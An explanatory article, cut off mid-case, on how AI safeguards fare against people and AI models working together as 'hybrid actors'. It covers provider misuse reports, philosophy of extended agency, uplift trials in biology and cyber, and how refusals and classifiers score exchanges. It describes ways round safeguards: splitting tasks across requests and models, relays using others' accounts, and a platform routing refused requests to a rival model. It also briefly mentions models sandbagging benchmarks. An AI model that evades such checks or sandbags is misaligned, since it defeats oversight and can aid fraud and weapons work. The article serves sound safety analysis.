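# Whether safeguards built for AI alone hold up against people and AI acting together

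## What a human-AI hybrid actor is, and what safeguards take for granted

A human-AI hybrid actor is one or more people and one or more AI systems that pursue a single goal, working together so closely that neither side would get the result alone. The idea matters in AI safety because the companies that run AI models guard against misuse largely by focusing on the model. They test what it can do, train it to decline harmful requests, filter its conversations and review its work when it uses tools. But much real misuse comes from people who use these systems as they would use staff. The person then supplies the intent and the model supplies much of the skill, so safety checks on the model alone can find nothing wrong.

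In an invented case, a man with debts and no technical training decides to rent out a holiday house that does not exist. He asks an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a set goal, to build a website for a small letting agency, write the listing, answer enquiries in four languages and draft the rental contract. The agent finishes the site in an afternoon and handles three hundred conversations over the next month. The man opens a bank account and collects the deposits. He could not have built or run the business himself, though the agent would not have started it on its own. Honest landlords ask for the same website, listing and contract, so the content of the work alone does not reveal its purpose. Work like this, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends, is called dual use.

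For the people involved, "neither side would get the result alone" means that they would not have got it with the time, money and skill they had. They may still have had other options in principle. A rich state could hire programmers in place of an AI system, and a patient fraudster could learn web design. How much the AI adds, called uplift, is a matter of degree, so no sharp line separates hybrid actors from people who merely used a chatbot along the way.

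### Four forms of coupling

Some of the most detailed public evidence on such couplings comes from providers, the companies that run models and offer access to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic chose cases that were notable or novel, and a provider can describe only the actors it caught. The cases are therefore good evidence that a form of coupling exists, but a poor guide to how common it is.

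In the loosest form, the AI system advises and the person acts. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong, write requests for quotes in three languages and draft tender documents, likely on behalf of Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic says each request looked mundane by itself. He also used browser agents to collect prices from vendors' sites, which goes beyond advice.

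A person who directs agents also hands the execution over to them. In an espionage operation that Anthropic links to Russia, agents handled most stages, from setting up servers to sending phishing emails and sorting stolen mail. The operators stepped in mainly to adjust the scaffolding, which is the code, tools and stored instructions around a model that let it chain steps together. A weapons cell in northern Yemen divided engineering work among several copies of Claude, with one writing guidance code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code. In a data theft by a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, agents did nearly all the work of taking login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

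The roles can also be reversed, with the AI system dealing with customers and people doing what it cannot. Software can talk to a customer for weeks, but a person has to hold the bank account, show a face on a video call or pick up a parcel. The holiday-house fraud works this way once the website is running. The man still owns the scheme, but on most days he only handles the money.

Finally, several people and several models can form a network in which nobody does the whole job. Two linked Iranian units, each with its own way of working, used 16 accounts that Anthropic later banned to build tools for one central surveillance system. A military researcher in China ran a model on his own internal network alongside Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also reports that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work and seldom keep to one platform.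 A further complication is relays, which are resellers that pass many customers' requests to a model through accounts or keys that are not theirs. Anthropic found one that served a dozen customers.

### When a coupled pair counts as one agent

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that an agent's thinking can extend beyond the skull. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it with a button takes about 300 in total, and players often press the button to find out whether the shape would fit. Clark and Chalmers concluded that if a part of the world does something we would call thinking if it happened in the head, that part belongs to the thinking. The person and the device then form a "coupled system", in which both steer behaviour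 and losing either makes the whole less capable.

Their best-known example extends the argument to beliefs. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes, while another visitor would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked. They point to four features: he consults the notebook constantly, can reach its contents easily, endorses them automatically, and consciously endorsed them in the past. They regard the last as open to dispute. They also allow that another person, such as a secretary or a collaborator, might serve the same function as the notebook, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility.

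The holiday-house fraudster meets most of the conditions on this list. He consults the agent about everything, it is always available, and he endorses its work automatically, sending out its contracts unread. He fails only the disputed condition, since he never approved most of what the agent wrote. Someone who switches between rival companies' models from day to day fits less well, because Clark and Chalmers require reliable coupling and treat a one-off look at a guidebook as a much weaker case. Their theory is also about where beliefs are stored, as in a notebook, so it is a poor match for an agent that acts on its own, such as one that answers forty enquiries while its owner sleeps.

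Theories of group agency fit that part better. Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) treats some organised groups as agents in their own right, and List (2021) compares such groups, including corporations, courts and states, with AI systems. To count as an agent, a group as a whole must rationally form and revise its picture of the world and act on that picture to pursue its goals. The letting business meets these conditions on a modest reading, because the AI agent keeps the record of which weeks are taken, the man sets the goal, and the two act consistently together. Scattered criminal affiliates who each bring their own tools might not meet them, even where an investigator has good reason to treat them as one operation.

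*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extended agents from collective agents. An extended agent is a person with a device built into how she thinks, like a taxi driver who can cross the city only with her navigation app. A collective agent consists of several parties that each act for themselves. On this account, a device extends its user only if it is not autonomous. Present-day AI agents are hard to place because they work for long stretches without supervision, but on a goal that somebody else gave them.

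*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), by a philosopher at Zhejiang University, goes further and argues that a person and an AI system can form a true collective agent. Its three criteria are aligned goals, complementary abilities, and stable interaction. The first requires the AI to act in line with society's ethical norms, so read strictly, it would exclude every criminal pair. That seems a mistake in a theory of agency, since a company can be a collective agent even when it acts unethically.

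The obvious objection is that someone who uses a tool is still just a user. On this view, the man is a fraudster with a good tool, just as a forger is a criminal with a good printer. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argued more generally, against the extended mind, that a process can be tightly coupled to a thing without that thing being part of it. The Zhejiang paper discusses a related worry called "cognitive bloat". If contributing to a result were enough to make something part of the agent, the agent would include everything useful, even the fraudster's bank.

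Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, argued against the tool view in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999), where he called a gunman together with his gun a "hybrid actor". He rejected both the slogan that guns kill people and the reply that people do. He argued that the person and the gun combine into a new actor, which may acquire a new goal. For example, someone who wanted only to injure may want to kill once he is holding a gun. Anthropic's cyber cases give little support to the idea of a new goal, since people kept choosing the targets. The tool view explains the aims of those campaigns well, but it explains their capability much less well. Anthropic judges that a year earlier, campaigns of this size would have needed many skilled operators.

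Whether the device is part of the agent or merely acts on it matters less than the length of the debate suggests. Telakivi and colleagues cite other philosophers for the view that the largest open questions about responsibility are the same either way. The practical question is what to examine. If the man is only a user, a provider can assess the model and the police can deal with the man, and nothing is lost by keeping the two inquiries separate. But if the ability to do harm arises from the combination, both inquiries can be done well and still miss it. The definition of a hybrid actor requires only that the ability arise from the combination. The AI need not have intentions or share the blame.

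### The unit each safeguard examines

The earliest safeguards are capability tests, which a provider runs before releasing a model to measure what it can do in dangerous fields. They use standard question sets, expert graders and red teams (people who try to draw harmful output from the model), and they evaluate the model alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the people in such tests mostly grade the model and are not part of what is tested. Google, for instance, asked specialists whether its models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Red-team exercises tend to end when harmful text appears, so they don't test what a person could do with it.

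Once a model is in use, developers rely on refusal training and classifiers. Refusal training makes a model decline requests it judges harmful. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller system that scores requests or answers and can block or flag them. Both work on the text that passes between user and model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, attributes most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to faults in the model, such as harmful values or limited knowledge. In the holiday-house case, the model's values could be excellent, but it doesn't know that there is no house, and the only person who does has no reason to tell it.

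Usage policies are a provider's rules on what its models may do for people, and the provider enforces them mainly by closing accounts. Anthropic also used the account as its unit of study when it examined 832 banned accounts to study malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026. An account doesn't always correspond to one person, though. It may belong to a deployer, a business that builds a service for thousands of customers on a provider's model and sets the model's standing instructions. Policy testing focuses on the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how outside experts test the company's policies by assessing model outputs under challenging prompts.

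Agent monitoring uses logs, classifiers or human investigators to check what an agent does over a whole run. It can therefore catch a series of steps that are harmless individually but add up to something a reviewer would stop. However, it covers only the period from the instruction to the software's last action. The log of the agent building the letting agency's website would show competent web development, but not the deposits paid into the man's bank account.

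The fraud therefore passes all four checks. Tests find no dangerous ability in the model, the exchanges read like a landlord's, the account has a clean history, and the agent did what its user asked. These findings are all correct, but none of the checks covers how the model, exchanges, account and agent relate to a person's purpose and to events outside the provider's systems, which is what makes this a fraud.

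Investigations by a provider's own staff come closest to examining the actor. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that reviews suspicious activity, works out who is behind it where the evidence allows, and then bans the accounts involved. The team tied nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work, so reviewing each account separately would have cleared nearly the whole group. But these investigations start only after something has attracted attention. They rely mostly on one company's records, supplemented by what partners share, and the company still enforces its decisions by closing accounts. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni cell, its members had built an offline simulation toolkit that did not need Claude.

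### The person as the source of the harm

Most writing on human oversight treats the person as a safeguard against an AI system that may err or discriminate: the person watches the system and steps in when needed. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Drawing on earlier work, *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists what an overseer needs: enough knowledge of the system, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and "fitting intentions", which means wanting to do the job properly.

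The holiday-house fraudster has the first three. He knows what his agent is for, he can stop it at any moment, and nobody is forcing him. Ditz and colleagues consider a malicious overseer whom an organisation hires by mistake, and they call this an extreme case. Among hybrid actors that commit crimes, malicious overseers are the normal case. Their model of oversight also separates users from overseers and gives overseers greater powers, but a person who directs an agent on his own computer is both. A prompt that asks for human approval before a risky step protects him from the agent's mistakes but does not protect his victims.

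This safeguard is usually called keeping a human "in the loop". Anthropic uses the phrase in its account of AI-run cyberattacks: "Humans remained in the loop by setting the targets of attacks".

### Three tests of whether a safeguard holds up

A safeguard can work against a hybrid actor in three respects, and it is easy to mistake success in one for success in another.

A refusal does not prevent the harm if the fraudster then gets the same website from another company's model. Delay and added cost still prevent some harm, because some people give up.

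Detecting a hybrid actor means connecting the people, accounts and models well enough to recognise them as a single operation, ideally before it has finished. A safeguard that only flags one message has not done this.

A victim, a regulator or a court must be able to identify a person or company and hold them to account. An accountability gap exists when neither the user nor the provider can readily be held to account.

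In one of Anthropic's cases, a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic detected him, reconstructed what he had built and closed his account. The ban ended his engineering work with Claude but did not stop the surveillance, because the platform runs on local models inside the country. His client was the state, so it is hard to say who would hold anyone accountable.

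## Measuring what a person and an AI can do together

Providers test a model's capabilities before release, so these tests are the first chance to notice how much the model would help someone with bad intentions. A score for the model alone can overstate the danger if users cannot elicit everything the model can do, or understate it if they supply what the model lacks, such as manual skill or the ability to recognize nonsensical answers.

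Vaccaro and colleagues find weaknesses in all the usual methods. Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, are fast and easy to repeat. But a model may deliberately underperform on them (sandbagging), and scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general ability, so a developer can present a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Human raters and red teams assess what the model writes, not what a person could do with it. Red-team reports also rarely include a baseline, so readers can't tell whether a search engine would have helped just as much.

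### Three conditions and two ratios

Vaccaro and colleagues propose an experiment with at least three conditions, all using the same task. In the first, people work alone with search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools. In the second, the AI system works alone. In the third, people work with the AI through the interface they would have in real life. People working alone need their ordinary tools so that researchers don't credit the AI with help that a search engine would have given. The AI-alone condition keeps researchers from crediting a partnership when the person only passed on the model's finished answer.

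Call the average result of people alone H, that of the AI alone AI, and that of people with the AI HAI. The uplift ratio is then

U = HAI / H

and the synergy ratio is

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

where max(H, AI) means whichever of the two is larger. If U is above 1, people do better with the AI than without it. If S is above 1, the pair does better than its stronger member.

Here is an invented example, in which a novice and an expert attempt the same task with the same model.

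| | Person alone (H) | AI alone (AI) | Both (HAI) | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 40% | 50% | 5 | 1.25 |
| Expert | 60% | 40% | 75% | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The novice's uplift is 50/10, or 5. The AI is the stronger partner, so the synergy is 50/40, or 1.25. The expert is stronger than the AI, so both ratios are 75/60, or 1.25. A test of the model alone gives 40% in both rows, so it doesn't show that the AI makes the novice five times as likely to succeed, or that the expert and the AI together are the most capable of all.

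Synergy is rarer in practice than this example suggests. In a 2024 meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that the combinations did better on average than people working alone but worse than the better of the two partners. They tended to fall short of the stronger partner when that was the AI and to outperform it when that was the person. The experiments mostly concerned harmless work, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such results don't carry over easily to malicious tasks, where the concern is what one determined user can achieve rather than the average user. Even so, misuse trials since then have mostly followed the same pattern, with large uplift in some settings and little synergy.

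### What the ratios hide

The same ratio can come from different absolute gains. U is 5 whether success rises from 1% to 5% or from 10% to 50%, but among a hundred people who try, the first change produces four more successes and the second produces forty. The expert in the table has a U of only 1.25 but gains 15 percentage points, more than the 4 points a novice gains by going from 1% to 5%. Estimating harm therefore requires the raw scores as well as the ratio, and some idea of how many people of each type would try.

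The ratio also can't be calculated when H is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case as a "novel-capability flag", meaning that the AI has made possible something the person could not do at all and that the model warrants the closest scrutiny. The idea is sound, but small trials can raise the flag by chance. If ten unaided novices all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. One success among ten assisted novices would then raise the flag without showing that the AI had helped.

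Sample size matters for ordinary results too. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a U of 5, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They also want researchers who find no significant difference to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. Without that test, a nonsignificant result may mean only that the trial was small.

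The number of people a trial needs depends on how often people succeed without the AI. By a standard approximation, a trial needs about 30 people in each group to have 95% power if the AI raises success from 10% to 50%, but about 470 if it raises success from 1% to 5%, even though the AI multiplies the success rate by five in both cases (U = 5). Small trials are therefore least informative about the hardest tasks, which unaided people almost always fail, and these include most of the tasks that worry governments.

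Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that call on similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task by 18 features, such as the expertise it needs and how easily others would detect it, and using these to calculate how similar the proxy is to the real task. Researchers would then run experiments on pairs of tasks to find out how similar a proxy must be for its results to predict uplift on the real task.

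The method is still a sketch. Its worked example uses numbers assumed for illustration, which give a biology proxy with a similarity of 0.78 an 88% chance of being valid and a proxy with no similarity at all a 68% chance. The standard for validity is also low. It requires a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Nobody can ethically measure uplift on the most dangerous targets, so researchers have to check the method on milder tasks and then trust that it works for the dangerous ones.

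### Whose uplift to measure

In the invented example, the same model gave a U of 5 or 1.25, depending on who used it. Because the choice of participants affects the result, a developer has to decide which attackers it is worried about before it recruits anyone.

James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) examines how twelve developers' published safety policies described potential attackers as of April 2026. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The policy of Magic, a coding company, is far more specific about cyberattacks. It describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and a million dollars of computing. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. Anthropic's describes several for biological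 and chemical weapons but none for cyberattacks.

James Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers set graded levels for six attributes of the attacker: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time horizon. Testers then use this profile to make choices they otherwise make by habit, such as how many attempts to allow. An attacker with months to spare can try a hundred times, while a hurried one tries five. A release test has to anticipate people who have not acted yet, whereas cybersecurity's detailed catalogues of attackers and Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts record what known attackers did.

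The proposal matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. James Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions.

### Uplift at the keyboard

The clearest evidence of large uplift comes from biology problems that people solve on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and design problems from eight sets of tests. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and with the internet alone. Another 47, who had science training and could program, mostly did one long task each, under one of the two conditions. Participants working with AI could switch between several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's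 o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, as did those using the internet alone.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer with and without AI, rather than U. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so U is about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had ample time.

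One of the eight tests showed no uplift. On a long virology design task, unaided novices scored 58.2% and assisted novices 53.4%, a U of 0.92. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. A missing section in the instructions and some refusals by the models also made the result harder to interpret.

Synergy was mostly absent. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3% while a model alone scored 49.2%, so S was about 0.5. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41.3% and models alone averaged 41.1%. Novices with AI did clearly better than models alone only on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of hard academic questions, where they scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. That result is weak evidence of synergy, because a few participants found questions from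 this test posted in full online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

The novices seem to have held the models back. Most (83%) tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when models gave different answers. Those who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. In a setting like this, the model's score alone measures danger fairly well, and if it errs, it overstates the danger. But the novices were answering exam questions with right answers, and the model fully had the skill they lacked.

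### Uplift in the laboratory

Models of the same generation helped novices much less in a real laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published reflections by one of the researchers behind the largest such trial. He explains that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could use that knowledge in the laboratory.

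Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had made them.

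The main result was null. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). U was therefore 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The strongest sign of a difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, but this just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

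Final success is a crude measure when so few people reach it. Hong and colleagues also tracked progress through 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed each step but one. This suggests that AI helped novices get started and keep going. Someone with more than eight weeks might be able to finish, though the trial did not test this.

The transcripts help explain the gap between the models' benchmark scores and participants' results in the lab. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials, which novices would have struggled to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what healthy cells or clean technique look like. People who used the AI more did no better on the cell task. Over the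 eight weeks, confidence that AI was useful fell among those who had it and rose among those who didn't.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore weak evidence against a modest effect. However, the upper limit of 2.62 is well below the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example of a safety concern. The trial makes a fivefold uplift on the core tasks unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but its results don't apply to experts, newer models or people with better tools.

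*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from these trials that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That matters for hybrid actors because much of the work in Anthropic's cases, such as writing code and sorting stolen mail, is done on a computer. The gap may narrow as robots take on laboratory work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on their own on three computer-based biology tasks, including writing code for a laboratory robot, and every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In a follow-up, scripts written by one OpenAI model ran on a real robot and assembled DNA. A novice with such a robot would need less manual skill, the lack of which held back participants in Hong's trial.

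### What experts gain

Few trials involve the people most likely to succeed at something dangerous, who already have some training. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document of test results that Anthropic published with the model in April 2026, describes one such trial. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

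This trial has all three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for, though on a very small scale. Six people had only the internet, and twelve biologists had a version of Mythos Preview without refusal training. Anthropic also ran the model as an agent five times with no participant. The twelve biologists wrote significantly better protocols than the six people with only the internet. They averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 4.0 for the agent and 6.6 for another ten people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6.

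On average, the biologists added nothing to what the model could do by itself, as with the novices at the keyboard. No participant produced a complete protocol, but the best one by an assisted biologist had two critical failures, while every agent run had at least three. With only twelve people and five runs, this difference could be luck. Still, the best result in a group matters more than the average for misuse, because one working protocol is enough.

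### Thinner evidence on cyberattacks

The evidence is weaker for cybersecurity than for biology, even though cybersecurity seems easier to study because exercises need no laboratory and success is easy to check. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of earlier trials includes one cyber study, which Meta ran on its Llama 3 models, now several generations old. Sixty-two employees attempted hacking challenges both with and without the model, and Meta found no significant difference.

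More recent work mostly describes how people use the tools. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 participants with an AI assistant at a live "capture-the-flag" contest, where players break into practice systems to find hidden text. It also compared assisted players with fully autonomous agents on the same challenges. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, studied how a novice got started in such contests with an agent framework and concluded that the framework lowered the initial barrier by providing overview and structure. Neither study randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, so neither gives a reliable estimate of U.

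The real campaigns in the first section are in some ways better evidence that uplift in hacking exists. Anthropic judged that these campaigns would earlier have needed many skilled operators, which is in effect an estimate of U. But the estimate has no control group and is based only on attackers whom Anthropic caught. Experiments on phishing and scams have control groups, but they measure how victims respond and belong under fraud rather than hacking.

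### How far release decisions use these trials

Joint measurement is becoming more common, but it started out rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta had run such trials on earlier models but had not made them a regular part of releases.

Anthropic now considers these trials in its release decisions but does not rely on them alone. The company had said in advance that it would consider the virus protocol result notable if assisted participants averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and they averaged well above that. Anthropic still found it hard to be confident that Mythos Preview could not significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and it applied strong classifiers and access controls. For the higher threshold,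 which concerns new weapons far worse than past catastrophes, it relied partly on another trial, in which ten PhD-level biologists used the model to draft catastrophic scenarios. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Because all ten participants had the model, the trial tested what they could do with it but did not measure uplift.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses a human trial to support the model's open-weight release. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and concludes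 that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

That conclusion goes further than the trial allows. Nobody worked without AI, so there is no H and U cannot be calculated. The zeros show that a typical novice made almost no progress in five hours with either model. Reflection AI treats one participant's score of 56 as an outlier, but a safety test exists partly to find such people. Without an unaided group, nobody can tell whether the model or the participant's own ability explains the score.

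Reflection AI compared Beam with a rival model to find out whether the release would add to the risk already present. This is a reasonable question for a single release, but risk can build up unnoticed if every release is judged this way. If each of ten successive models gives users 1.1 times the success of the one before, every release looks nearly harmless, yet the last model gives 2.6 times the success people had before the first. Anthropic avoids this by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023. However, a fixed baseline gets harder to recreate every year, because it becomes harder to find participants who haven't used AI, or even a search engine without it.

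### Slow trials and fast models

The most practical objection to joint testing is that it takes too long. Hong and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. GPT-5 came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. Novices assisted by 2025 models had scored 41% on the human pathogens test. On a later release of that test, Reflection AI found that 13 open-weight models scored between 48% and 61% with no human help. A provider that waited for a full trial before every release would either stop releasing models or base its decisions on tests of old ones.

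Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point and propose using a statistical model to predict U from a new model's benchmark scores. Researchers would reserve human trials for spot checks and for cases where the forecast crosses a set limit. There is currently little data for fitting such a model. Their table of past trials contains nine uplift ratios, from 0.94 to 2.5, for several different tasks. People have not forecast these effects well either. Before the laboratory trial, experts and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative, since Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview saturates many of its most concrete tests.

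Providers could also use the synergy ratio to save time. Where the AI is the stronger partner and S is at or below 1, the AI alone does at least as well as the average pair, so a quick test of the model gives a rough upper limit on what most users will achieve with it. The trials on exam questions and written protocols mostly fit this description, and providers could reasonably run fewer of them, while watching for the exceptional user who beats the model. The limit no longer applies when the person brings something the model lacks, such as a laboratory, years of training or a bank account. Providers would learn most by running their slow and costly human trials on those cases.

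## Refusals and content filters: judging one exchange at a time

After a model is released, refusal training and classifiers have to block harmful requests. How well they work against someone like the holiday-house fraudster depends on what they can detect in the text of an exchange and on what he loses if his request is refused.

### How a model comes to refuse

When he asks for a rental contract in German, the model receives one long text containing any standing instructions from a deployer, the conversation so far, the files he has attached and the new request. From this text, the model computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

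Refusal training shifts these probabilities. The developer rewards the model for declining requests that human raters or another model have judged harmful, and for answering the rest. Afterwards, when a request resembles the harmful ones, the model is more likely to begin with "I can't help with that" than with an answer. Many current models write out some reasoning first, which can include guesses about the user's aims, but those guesses are based on the same text. A request for a German rental contract doesn't resemble the harmful ones, so the model writes the contract.

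In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied what triggers refusals, using 2,390 requests that students had made to AI models while defending computer networks in an American competition. Given one refused request and one answered request, they could identify the refused one about 83% of the time from a numerical summary of each request's meaning, compared with 50% for guessing. Using alarming words such as "exploit" together with claims of authorisation, they could do so only 57% of the time. The models, all from 2024, seem to have reacted to how similar a request's meaning was to that of harmful requests. Newer models may recognise harmful requests better, but no model can use a request's meaning to tell an honest person from a dishonest one who sends the same words.

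### How a classifier scores an exchange

A classifier adds a second check. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer, but the answer classifier did not receive the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a replacement that scores the answer together with the prompt and updates the score as the model writes.

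The first stage is very cheap because it reuses numbers that the model computes anyway as it produces each token. If a_t stands for these numbers at token t, the stage computes

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

where w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of neighbouring tokens before applying σ, so that one odd word does not set off an alarm. A high score at this stage blocks nothing. It sends the exchange to a second stage, which combines the same kind of check with a separate language model trained as a classifier, and only this stage can stop the answer.

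The first stage can therefore have a low threshold for flagging exchanges without annoying many users. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Red teams attacked it for more than 1,700 hours without finding one method that drew out answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to all eight test questions. These results apply only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the fields Anthropic trained the system to cover.

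Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, and passes most of the requests they block to a less capable model, which may still answer them.

The company also has to decide where to set the threshold. Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. It calls these requests the "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had cut these blocks by about 85% by August 2026 but still barred work such as virology and toxicology.

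A little arithmetic shows when a wide margin makes sense. Suppose a share p of the people who send a certain request mean harm. Answering lets each of them do extra damage D, and blocking costs each honest sender C. Blocking is the better policy if

p × D > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + D)

If D is ten times C, blocking is worthwhile only when more than one sender in eleven means harm. If D is a million times C, as it might be for a pandemic virus, about one in a million is enough. The rule can't be used to separate harmful senders from honest ones, because everyone who sends the same text gets the same score. D includes only the damage that the answer adds, so if a harmful sender can get equal help elsewhere, D is close to zero and the block burdens only honest people.

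### What the text leaves out

The text of the exchange doesn't show the fraudster's purpose, what he will do with the contract later, or what he could do without the model. It also doesn't show what other help he has, such as a rival company's model or a friend with a bank account. A classifier gives a paragraph of laboratory advice the same score whether it saves a virologist five minutes or gives a student the one step she was missing.

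*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) traces two mistakes, refusing legitimate requests and allowing harmful ones, to this lack of context. A person can also split work across several requests or models, so that no single exchange contains all of it. Sometimes even an entire conversation reveals little. In a dating-app network that Anthropic shut down, the deception was not visible in any exchange.

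### Five biology cases

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes five biology cases that show where its filters blocked work and where they let it through. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim any of them intended harm.

In the first case, a user asked in May 2026 for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The applicants aimed to make the virus spread more easily and escape immunity, which could help vaccine developers but could also produce a more dangerous virus. The biology classifier blocked every exchange about the application. Anthropic investigated further, partly because the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute, and traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. The developer had set up the platform to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude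 would refuse. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

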